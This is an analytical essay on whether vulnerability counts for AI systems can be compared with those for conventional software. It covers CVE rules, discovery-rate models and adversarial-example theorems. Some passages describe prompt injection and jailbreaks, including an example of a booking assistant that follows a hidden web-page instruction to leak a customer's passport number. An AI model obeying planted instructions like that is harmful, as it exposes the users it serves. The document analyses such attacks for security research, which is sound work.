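# Can vulnerability counts for AI systems be compared with those for conventional software?

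## What a vulnerability count measures, and the argument from software to AI

A vulnerability is a condition in a computer system that lets someone violate the system's security policy, for instance by reading private files or running commands on another person's machine. Programmers introduce such flaws by accident, and researchers and attackers later find some of them. The main public list of discovered flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which is the source of most headline totals about software security. People have found new flaws in software every year for decades, and some people conclude that the same will happen with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whether that conclusion holds, and whether the two kinds of flaw can be compared on one scale, depends first on what a vulnerability count measures.

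### From a report to a record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow a breach of a security policy, even an unwritten one. A CVE record is the entry for one vulnerability in the CVE list, and each has a unique number. A CNA is an organisation authorised to assign those numbers. Many CNAs are software vendors; others are open-source projects, research groups or national response teams.

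Suppose a student finds that a malformed image can make a photo viewer run any commands hidden in the image. She reports this to the company that makes the viewer. If the company is a numbering authority, it gets the first chance to handle the report. Its staff decide whether the fault is a vulnerability and how many vulnerabilities the report contains, and they assign a number to each. If the flaw is already public and the company either declines to act or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme decides instead. Once a number is public, the authority has 72 hours to publish the record. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw and link to at least one public source about it.

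Whether a fault qualifies is partly a matter of judgement. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, the numbering authority for a small family of programming languages, sets four conditions: the flaw exists in released software, an outsider can realistically trigger it, the result harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the flaw breaks a protection that the designers intended. By this standard, a function that crashes on bad input has a bug rather than a vulnerability, unless an attacker can cause the crash from across a trust boundary. The CVE Program also requires an authority to withdraw a number if nobody discloses the flaw, so a company that finds and fixes its own flaws without disclosing them adds nothing to the list.

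Records then enter the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST's analysts add details such as the affected products and a severity score. The score, usually given on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10, is a judgement about what an attacker could do with the flaw. For years NIST tried to add these details to every record, but it gave up that aim on 15 April 2026, and records outside its priority groups now wait with no date for analysis (NIST, 2026). One priority group consists of flaws on the known-exploited list, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* (ThaiCERT, 2026) describes the list as a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. An entry on it therefore means that attackers have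 used the flaw, which a severity score does not show.

### When two flaws get two numbers

Two flaws get separate records if a developer can fix each without fixing the other. For example, if the student's photo viewer misreads the image header in one place and the colour table in another, and each mistake can be fixed separately, there are two records. By contrast, in an example from the CVE Program, one arithmetic error is the only thing that makes a program write past the end of its memory, so the error and the resulting write count as one vulnerability.

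The rule has large effects across products. If twenty photo viewers all include the same faulty image library, they share one number. If twenty companies each wrote their own faulty code, the flaws get twenty. A CVE total is therefore closer to a count of possible repairs than to a count of endangered machines or of ways to attack them. (Nobody needs to have made the repair yet; a flaw without a fix can still have a number.)

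If an authority cannot tell whether two issues are separately fixable, it should assign one number, but if it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code, it should assign two. The programme expects authorities to use discretion in deciding how many vulnerabilities to count, and it lets them merge or split records afterwards. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, a blog post from a security vendor, calls the definition of "independently fixable" too vague to be of practical use. That is one vendor's complaint, but two careful people could count the same report differently.

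The CVE Program has not always used this unit. Its *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed using independent fixability instead of vulnerability type to decide how many numbers to assign. The present unit also fits a particular picture of a flaw, in which a programmer makes a mistake, someone notices, and a small local change to the code corrects it. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this picture and adds that even ordinary software does not always match it.

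### Introduced, present, found, exploited

A yearly total blurs four quantities. Take the photo viewer again, with invented figures. On 1 January it contains 40 vulnerabilities, none of them known. During the year its developers release updates that introduce 10 more. Researchers find 15, the developers repair 12 of those, and attackers use 2. The stock of flaws, meaning all the vulnerabilities present at a given time whether or not anyone has found them, follows from simple bookkeeping:

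stock at year's end = stock at the start + flaws introduced − flaws removed = 40 + 10 − 12 = 38.

The product's CVE total is 15 if every find becomes public and gets its own CVE number. This total is the discovery rate, the number of flaws found per unit of time, and it depends on the stock of flaws and the effort people put into looking. If the company doubles its rewards the next year and researchers find 30, the total doubles, though the developers may have introduced no more flaws than before. The total can also fall because researchers lose interest.

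In real data, only part of this is visible. Nobody can count all the flaws that exist because, as O'Reilly's *You Created a Machine Learning Application. Now Make Sure It's Secure* observes, developers may create vulnerabilities that no one ever discovers. The year in a CVE number is when someone disclosed the flaw, published its record or reserved the number, so a mistake from 2009 can carry a 2026 number. Search effort is also changing fast. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) names AI models that can find flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, among the causes of the faster pace of reports. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports more than 100,000 CVEs for the year, which is a count of flaws that people found and recorded. It does not measure how many flaws programmers introduced in 2026 or how many attackers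 used. Known-exploited lists provide evidence of exploitation, but they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed.

### Learned systems and three kinds of flaw

In a conventional program, a person writes the instructions. To block junk mail, a programmer might write a rule that rejects any message containing a certain phrase. To build a learned system for the same job, developers collect many messages that people have already sorted into junk and genuine, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the parameters, until the system's answers mostly agree with the sorting. The system still includes ordinary code, which does the arithmetic and passes text in and out, but no line of it states which messages are junk. The language models behind chatbots are built by the same basic method on a vastly larger scale.

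According to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), ordinary software follows explicit instructions, while machine learning systems rely on inscrutable learned parameters. The paper states that developers test these systems on particular cases and cannot make them free of errors with short code patches.

A product with AI in it can fail in two places, and people often mix in a third category with them. A fictional travel agency with an AI booking assistant illustrates each.

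A surrounding-code flaw is a conventional vulnerability in the software that trains, loads, serves or connects a model. For example, the agency's server loads model files without checking them, so an attacker who plants a doctored file gains control of the server. An engineer can repair the loader without changing the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a similar real case, which Microsoft's red team found while testing an AI video-processing service for weaknesses. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a malicious video file could make the service send requests to internal systems. The remedy was to update FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

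A model-behaviour flaw is an unwanted output or action that certain inputs cause the trained model itself to produce. For example, suppose a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction for any AI reader to send the customer's passport number to a stranger, and a booking assistant follows it. The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, which is text in material a model reads that the model treats as instructions. Two related kinds of input are the jailbreak, which makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the adversarial example, which someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong.

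An AI-found vulnerability is one that someone discovered with an AI tool, in any kind of software. If an agency runs such a tool on its old accounting program, which contains no AI, and finds a memory error, that discovery may add one to a CVE total, but it is not evidence of how many flaws AI systems have.

The categories can overlap, because "AI-found" describes how a flaw was found while the other two terms describe where it is. An AI tool could have found the faulty model loader, for example. The prose description in a CVE record wouldn't show this, because the CVE Program forbids crediting tools there, though an authority may name them in an optional field. Prompt injection can also involve both the model and the code around it. The assistant leaked the passport number partly because its model followed the hidden sentence and partly because the surrounding code gave it the number and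 a way to send it. AI vendors make a roughly similar distinction in their rules for outside researchers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) sorted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from those policies into flaws of AI systems, of models and of features, and found that 41 per cent were flaws of models.

### The argument from software

The argument under test runs as follows.

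1. New flaws in software have kept appearing despite decades of effort to prevent and remove them.
2. AI systems resemble software in the respects that caused this.
3. So new flaws in AI systems will keep appearing.

Versions of the argument from software to AI are common. Root Evidence (2026), a security vendor, claims that nothing about AI changes a pattern that has held for every form of software. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, drew a narrower parallel in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argued that defences against adversarial attack have either been broken or not yet faced a serious attempt to break them, and that the same is true of most software. Microsoft's red team holds that securing AI systems will never be finished, but it expects better design to largely contain prompt injection, as happened with the buffer overflow, a memory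 error that plagued software in the early 2000s. Flaws could thus keep appearing while becoming rarer or harder to use.

Another argument for the conclusion does not depend on the analogy. NIST describes a proof by Vassilev that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can get past them.

The analogy depends mostly on the word "caused" in premise 2, and writers on software offer several causes. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points to size, because a large program has too many possible executions for any method to explore them all. Root Evidence stresses that attackers invent new techniques, which were unknown when engineers designed the systems that later fell to them. O'Reilly's article blames deadlines that push security aside, in both software and machine learning. The programming language matters too. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), decades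 of research on securing C and C++, which leave memory safety largely to the programmer, had little success, and the best remedy for memory-safety flaws was to use other languages. That example supports premise 1 but also limits it, because a change of foundations can end one class of flaw.

CISA's *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* takes it as given that AI is software. For flaws in the surrounding code, that is nearly enough to establish premise 2. For flaws in model behaviour, the premise also needs evidence that the same causes operate in trained parameters, and there are known differences. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), many AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, whereas small code changes often fix software vulnerabilities. It also names software exceptions such as Spectre, a class of flaw in modern processors that has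 no general patch. This difference need not count against the conclusion, because if model behaviour is harder to repair, its flaws may persist for a reason that does not come from the history of software.

### Persistence and comparability

The argument's conclusion is that flaws in AI systems will persist. People often infer from this that the number of flaws in AI systems can be compared with the number in conventional software, but either claim could be true without the other.

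Showing that flaws persist in both software and AI systems does not require a common unit for counting them, only evidence that people who keep looking keep finding more flaws. Arguing from software to AI does require a shared cause and a clear statement of what persists. If old software products keep yielding flaws mainly because developers keep adding code, the analogy predicts new flaws in each new model but gives no reason to expect an endless supply from one model whose parameters stay fixed. If the cause is the number of possible inputs, the analogy predicts continuing discoveries in the unchanged model too. A long, well-funded search that stopped finding flaws would be evidence against persistence.

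Comparing the counts requires much more, starting with a common unit. If testers find 500 wordings of a jailbreak, the CVE rule would count them as one flaw or many depending on whether a developer could fix each one independently. But retraining the model may change its response to all 500, to some of them, or to inputs that no one has tried. Microsoft's red team notes that after one prompt has produced a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too, whereas conventional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible and explainable. CSET notes that defenders can often confirm a flaw in ordinary software without exploiting it, and that this seems less true of machine learning.

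The two counts would also have to use the same criteria for including flaws, and people dispute whether model behaviour qualifies for a CVE number. Both would have to be expressed as the same rate, such as flaws per product or per year of use. The search effort behind them would have to be similar, or at least recorded so that an analyst could correct for it.

Some testers of AI systems avoid the unit problem by reporting effort to first failure, meaning the expert hours, attempts or money they spend before they break a system's safeguards. Microsoft's red team describes the goal of practical security in similar terms, as making an attack cost more than it gains. An hour of testing is the same unit for a web browser and a chatbot. The comparison still needs testers of similar skill and access, and some agreement on which chatbot failure is as serious as a break-in through a browser.

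## Theory: does the supply of flaws in software run out?

Security writers call a product's vulnerabilities sparse when there are few enough that people who keep finding and repairing them will eventually have little left to find. They call vulnerabilities dense when there are so many that people can keep repairing them for decades and leave the product about as weak as before.

### Sparse or dense

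The question became prominent through an argument about whether the US National Security Agency should report flaws for repair or keep them secret for attacks when it finds them in software that both Americans and foreigners use. Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the right choice depends on how common flaws are. If they are sparse, each repair deprives everyone of a means of attack, including any foreign government that already has it. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different flaws, so repairing the ones Americans find barely slows down anyone else.

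Schneier, a writer on computer security, thought flaws were plentiful but still wanted the government to repair almost all of those it found. He reasoned that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so separate searchers tend to find the same ones. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private memory on web servers, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

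Dan Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, took the opposite view in a 2014 speech to the Black Hat conference (a copy is on Kill Screen). He noted that removing one of six flaws eliminates about 17 per cent of an attacker's options (he said 15), while removing one of six thousand eliminates less than 0.02 per cent. He believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them. He expected the high prices to draw more people into the search, and publication to make other countries' secret stockpiles worthless. He conceded that if flaws were plentiful, the plan would only raise costs for software makers and taxpayers. He also noted that machines had begun to write very large web applications that contained flaws, and that this might change his analysis in a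 direction he could not predict.

Geer and Schneier both stated beliefs about a quantity that neither had measured. A simple model helps clarify what measuring it would require.

### If every flaw is equally easy to find

Suppose a product starts with N vulnerabilities, its developers add no new ones, and they repair each one as soon as someone finds it. Suppose also that searchers find the same fraction b of the remaining flaws per year, whichever flaws remain. If R is the number remaining at time t, it shrinks at the rate bR:

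dR/dt = −bR, which gives R = N e^(−bt).

The expected number of flaws found by time t is N(1 − e^(−bt)), which is the amount by which the stock has fallen. The discovery rate is bR, or Nb e^(−bt). Both the stock and the discovery rate fall by the same percentage each year, so they approach zero but never reach it. The value of b depends on how many people are looking for flaws and how good their tools are.

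If N = 10,000 and b = 0.02 a year, searchers initially find about 200 flaws a year. After ten years they have found about 1,800, some 8,200 remain, and the rate has dropped to 164 a year. If search effort then quadruples, b rises to 0.08 and the rate jumps to about 655 a year, more than three times the initial rate, although 18 per cent fewer flaws remain than at the start. The rate takes almost another 15 years to fall back to 200 a year, and by then only 2,500 flaws remain. A count of 200 a year can therefore occur with either 10,000 or 2,500 flaws left to find.

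Firefox's count jumped in this way in 2026. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a scan of the browser's code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in version 148, and that work with an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in version 150. These are AI-found vulnerabilities in ordinary code. A better search (a higher b) is the natural explanation for the twelvefold rise, because the code is unlikely to have become twelve times worse between the two versions.

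Mozilla drew the bolder conclusion that the defects are finite and that defenders can at last find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the claim to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. Mozilla's reasons are that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and that an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mythos has found. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can make fixes and get them to users quickly.

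A single version of Firefox very likely has a finite number of flaws. An initial evaluation found 271, but that result is consistent with either 30 or 3,000 remaining. Finding them all also requires that no flaw be nearly impossible to find.

An analyst can do better with repeated searches. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrowed a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 78 frogs and takes them away, then catches 57 in a second hunt of the same length. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, that fraction is 1 − 57/78, or about 27 per cent, so the pond originally held about 290 frogs. This is the finite-stock model applied in steps. In software, patching a flaw corresponds to removing a frog, and Geer suggested that a steady rate of patches might mean that flaws are too dense for patching to deplete them.

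But a steady rate of discovery has to last a long time before it indicates an endless supply of flaws. In the example with 10,000 flaws and b = 0.02, searchers would expect to find 198 in the first year and 194 in the second. Chance alone would move each figure by about 14, so nobody could tell this finite stock from an endless one after two years.

### When some flaws are much harder to find

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued for a different kind of decline. His *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) built on a result he had published in 1999 with Robert Brady and Robin Ball. After testers have spent a long time t finding and repairing flaws in a large system, its failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/t. Doubling the time between failures therefore requires roughly doubling the total testing done on the system.

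One way to get this result is to keep the finite-stock model but let flaws differ. A flaw that searchers find at rate b contributes b e^(−bt) to the discovery rate at time t. Suppose the flaws are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many between b = 0.001 and b = 0.01 as between b = 0.01 and b = 0.1. The density of flaws at rate b is then K/b for some constant K, and adding up the contributions gives:

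discovery rate = ∫ (K/b) × b e^(−bt) db ≈ K/t.

By time t, searchers have removed most flaws that are much easier to find than those with b = 1/t, and they seldom find the much harder ones. Most of the flaws they find at that point have b near 1/t, so their finds shift to harder flaws as the search continues.

The two curves can look alike for years. For example, a product that people have searched at a steady pace for ten years might yield 200 flaws a year now and 100 a year ten years from now. Both models can fit that history, but their predictions for later years diverge.

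| Years of searching | Finds per year if flaws are equally easy to find | Finds per year under the 1/t model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 20 |

Researchers have fitted curves like these to the histories of real products, but a decade or two of data may not be enough to tell the curves apart.

A finite stock of flaws can produce the long tail in the right-hand column. In this example K is 2,000. If the easiest flaws have b = 10 a year and the hardest have b = 0.000001, the product started with 2,000 × ln(10,000,000), or about 32,000 flaws. Each tenfold increase in searching time finds about 4,600 more, and that continues for hundreds of thousands of years, so the supply is effectively endless for anyone running the software.

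Because some flaws are easier to find than others, the estimates that would show whether the supply runs out are also distorted. Geer's other method from biology is capture-recapture. If a biologist bands 41 frogs and releases them, and 6 of the 62 frogs in a later catch have bands, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs. A corrected formula that Geer prefers gives 377. The software equivalent is to have separate teams test the same product and count how many flaws they find in common.

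Suppose a product has 10,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy (b = 0.5) and 9,900 are hard (b = 0.005). Two teams work separately for a year. Each finds about 89 flaws, including about 16 that both find, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 89 × 89 / 16, or roughly 500 flaws, a twentieth of the true number. Overlap, which Schneier gave as a reason for repairing flaws, is therefore poor evidence that few remain. Geer, who knew of this problem, recommended first sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty. He added that the most skilled searchers do not reveal what they find.

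### The argument from the halting problem

These models take the size of the stock as given. Jonathan Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argued from the theory of computation that the stock is, for practical purposes, unlimited. If he is right, organisations should spend their money on fast patching and on systems that keep working after a break-in, rather than on trying to find every flaw.

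He starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which follows a finite list of instructions and reads and writes on an endless tape. Some programs for such a machine eventually stop and others run for ever. Suppose a checker could always predict which. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for all programs, whether they have such a property.

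Spring applied this to security by treating a vulnerability as a set of machine states that violate a security policy. He imagined a function that labels each state of any program as secure or not. Defining that function requires knowing how many states the program will pass through, which would reveal whether the program halts. No general method can determine whether a program halts, so none can compute the labelling function either. He concluded that no general method can discover all vulnerabilities, and that there will always be more of them.

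The last step does not follow. "Undecidable" means that no single method gives the right answer for every program, which implies nothing about how many flaws any one program has. For example, a program might carry out a harmless calculation and publish the user's passwords if the calculation ever halts. The program can do damage only if the calculation halts, so no general method can decide which programs of this kind are harmful, even though each has either one flaw or none.

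Spring's own construction has the same gap. The difficulty comes from counting the states, whether or not they are insecure, so the construction works equally well for a security policy that permits everything, under which no program has any vulnerabilities. He also treats "undecidable" as another word for "uncountable", which describes a collection too large for even an endless list. The set of programs that halt is undecidable but countable. Every program is a finite text, so the programs that halt can all go on one endless list, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it belongs there.

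Real computers are finite, but Spring argued that an internet connection lets a program read and write indefinitely, which makes it equivalent to a machine with an endless tape. He conceded that a program cut off from all input has finitely many flaws, but nobody could check every state for them. If such a program uses 3.5 of the 4 gigabytes of memory in a mid-range 2020 phone, the number of its possible states has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers regard a search as hopeless when the number of possibilities has 78 digits.

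This is a good argument against checking everything, but many states can share one flaw. Under the CVE Program's counting rule, one missing length check is one vulnerability, however many states a program can reach it from. If each separately fixable flaw needs a change to at least one line of its own, a program of a million lines has at most a million such flaws.

There is still a limit on what an analyst can know about the flaws that remain. Spring pointed out that running a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program malformed inputs until something breaks) for 300 hours and finding nothing reveals little about how many are left. In his view, the methods used to estimate frog populations don't help much either, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the outcomes of test runs are not statistically independent. Most software may well be full of flaws, but the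 evidence for that has to come from the flaws people find.

### A program that manufactures flaws

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) tried to close the gap with an example, a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory. They argued that it contains infinitely many vulnerabilities, each of which could have its own CVE number.

The program starts with eleven functions, each of which contains one classic flaw, such as copying text into a space too small for it. Each time someone runs it, it reads a counter n, writes a new piece of C code with five more flaws, compiles that code as a separate module and adds one to the counter. The flaws vary with n. In module 7, for instance, the undersized space holds 23 characters, and in module 42 it holds 58. After k runs the total is therefore:

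11 + 5k.

For any limit someone cares to name, enough runs will exceed it. To pass 1,000 flaws takes 198 runs, which produce 1,001.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipated that a numbering authority might treat the flaws as one mistake repeated many times and assign one number. They replied that each module is a separate component, that an engineer can repair module 7 without touching module 42, and that an attack on one would not work on the other without changes. Even if a critic rejects one of the five types of flaw, the other four still yield 4k flaws. For modules that already exist, this is a fair reading of the rule that separately fixable flaws get separate numbers. But the endless part of the supply comes from one generator, and an engineer who corrects its five templates prevents every future flaw at once.

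A more basic difficulty is that the code grows without limit. After any number of runs, the program and its modules contain a finite number of flaws, and the amount of code has grown along with that number. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos considered the objection that the program starts with only eleven flaws. They answered that flaws lie in what a program does when it runs as well as in its source text, and that in this sense a program that can write programs contains everything it could write. On that view, a text editor contains every flaw that anyone could type into it. They also accepted that their proof does not imply infinite flaws in any individual piece of software, and that people may still be able to find and repair every flaw in a well-engineered piece of software. The proof does not address Geer's question, which was about the share of a real product's flaws that one repair removes.

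The factory does work as an exaggerated picture of a real product that keeps growing. Add to the finite-stock model a developer who introduces a new flaws a year:

dR/dt = a − bR.

The stock then settles at a/b, and searchers find a flaws a year for as long as the developer keeps adding code. With b = 0.02 and 200 new flaws a year, the stock stays at 10,000 and searchers find 200 flaws a year indefinitely, even though they eventually find every individual flaw. This would produce the steady stream of patches that Geer describes. Mozilla also qualifies its optimistic claim that defects are finite, warning in a footnote that AI-written code could make bugs more complex at least as fast as AI tools get better at finding them.

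### Software with a proof

People have shown that some software has no flaws of certain kinds. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues describe how they wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved that its 8,700 lines of C never violate it. A computer program checked every step of the proof. As a result, no input can cause a buffer overflow in that code. Testing cannot show this, because it covers only the inputs that testers try.

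Rice's theorem did not prevent the seL4 proof, because it rules out a method that works for all programs and the seL4 team needed a proof for only one. The team could also design the kernel to make a proof feasible. Spring says that verification in general goes better when people develop the program and the proof together. His other examples of success include verified code that Microsoft put into the part of Windows that reads network traffic between virtual machines, and high-assurance flight software from a US defence research programme that ended up in a working Boeing prototype helicopter. The flight software used programming languages that were deliberately restricted so that they cannot express everything a Turing machine can do, which lets engineers prove more about each program.

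In their 2009 proof of seL4, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly, that about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code were right, that the boot code worked and that the hardware worked as documented. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The hardware assumption remains, and it can fail. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring rows, which no proof about C code can prevent.

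The other limit is the labor a proof requires. The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years for a program of fewer than 10,000 lines, and a browser has many millions of lines. Mozilla says it is not practical to stop and rewrite decades of older Firefox code in a safer language, let alone prove it correct. Most of the software that people attack is therefore likely to remain without such a proof for some time, although a verified kernel can limit the damage from flaws in the unverified programs running on it.

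A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. The proofs that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another leave out timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. Whether such a leak is a vulnerability depends on the security policy, and policies differ and change. Spring gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses. Answering strangers is the purpose of a server run for the public but a vulnerability in one set up for a single office, even when the two run identical code. Someone can therefore find a new vulnerability in an unchanged program because its users have started to expect a protection that its designers never promised.

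## Theory: can a trained model be free of failures?

A developer can remove a flaw from a program by adding a missing length check, but a trained model usually has nothing that corresponds to that check. For example, a junk-mail filter that reads 100-word messages, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, assigns a label to each of 10^400 possible messages. If it gets one in a million wrong, it mislabels 10^394 messages, far too many to list, and no single line of code causes any of these errors. A developer can block one of these messages by hand, but the filter will still mislabel the others.

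### Failures as a share of inputs

Theorists therefore tend to treat a model's failures as a set of inputs, here called E, and ask what share of inputs falls in it. Most of the 10^400 messages are gibberish that nobody sends, so each message is weighted by how likely people are to send it. The failure rate p is then the probability that the next input falls in E, which depends on the users as well as the model. The same filter might fail once in a million messages at a bank and once in a thousand at a hospital, where genuine mail often mentions drugs. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may cause a failure on one occasion and not on the next. For such a model, p is the average chance of failure over the prompts people send.

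If n queries are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = one in a million and n = one million, this gives 63 per cent. If developers reduce p tenfold, the chance drops to 9.5 per cent. If the model then receives ten times more queries, it returns to 63 per cent. For small p, the result depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures, so if use grows tenfold, p must fall tenfold to keep the chance the same.

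In the finite-stock model of software, each repair lowers the discovery rate. Finding a failure in a trained model does not by itself lower the failure rate. A model with a failure probability p of one in a million per query that answers a million queries a day will fail about once a day in its first year and in its tenth, unless someone changes the model or the queries.

Testing has a similar limit. Testers who try n random inputs and see no failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure probability p is below about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, p could still be three in a million, which would produce about 3,000 failures in a billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's probability of producing a given unwanted behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest probabilities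 they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast presumably holds only if later queries resemble those tested.

### Where independence breaks

The formula holds only if every query is a fresh draw from the same pool. Real queries repeat, so the chance of a failure also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. An average failure rate of one in a million could describe a model that fails once in a million attempts on every prompt, or a model that fails every time on one prompt in a million. Over a million fresh draws, nobody could tell these two models apart by their failure counts. But if a script sends one randomly chosen prompt a million times, the first model has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance. The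 pool can also change, for example when a company that tested its chatbot in English opens it to speakers of other languages.

Attackers violate the assumption most, because they choose each query based on earlier answers. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed how much the failure rate on random inputs can differ from what a search finds. They invented a task with a known right answer: telling whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, so each point was a list of 500 numbers. They trained a neural network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points.

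A guided search of up to 1,000 steps nevertheless found errors. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Someone who sends random points will therefore almost never see an error, even though a search can find one near almost any point. Once an attacker publishes such an input, other people can copy it and may make the network fail almost every time.

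### Why errors lie close to ordinary inputs

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a model makes errors on this task at any appreciable rate, a typical point must be close to one. Errors on the inner sphere are farthest from the average point when they form a single patch, say around the north pole. On an ordinary globe, a patch covering 1 per cent of the surface starts at about 78 degrees north, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies within a few degrees of the equator, so a patch covering 1 per cent must reach down to about 6 degrees north, which is close to almost every point on the sphere.

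In symbols, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of:

Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √n,

where p is the error rate, n is now the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Developers who make the model ten thousand times more accurate therefore only double the distance an attacker has to cover. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit whatever their design.

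The theorem applies only if a model makes some errors, and on this task a model can reach an error rate p of exactly zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary between the two spheres they could write down as a formula. With an unlimited supply of training points, it learned a boundary with no errors. With only a million, most of the 500 coefficients that shape the boundary ended up outside the correct range, although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. When they started a network at a perfect solution and kept training it, it had adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. Training optimized the average score, which improved while the worst cases got worse.

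### Do the theorems fit real images?

The result is weaker for real images because they are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network that got 0.7 per cent of the digits wrong had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The hypothetical errors were about five times as far away, so geometry leaves room to make such a network more robust without first making it more accurate.

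Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They measured a change to an image by its length ε, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A change of length 1 could turn one value from 0 to 1, or alter 100 values by a tenth each. Take a class of images, such as cats, to which the model assigns no more than half of all possible images. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least:

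1 − U e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread over all possible images. If the class is spread evenly, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97 per cent.

But U can be enormous. If an image has 3,072 values and cat pictures use only half of the range of each value, U is 2^3072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. A change of that length could alter every value in the image by a third of its range, which anyone would notice. Shafahi and colleagues accept that concentrated classes may escape the theorem. To see whether concentration matters in practice, they compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Both datasets have ten classes, but the photographs, which vary much more, were far easier to attack. They concluded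 that the complexity of the images explains the difference more than the number of dimensions does. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how changes are measured.

The theorem also defines a successful attack broadly, as any change that moves an image out of its original class, even if a person would see the altered image as a member of another class. This lets the theorem cover every possible classifier, but part of what it proves is that classes spread through the same space must lie close together. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an earlier result of this type that applies even to a classifier with no ordinary errors.

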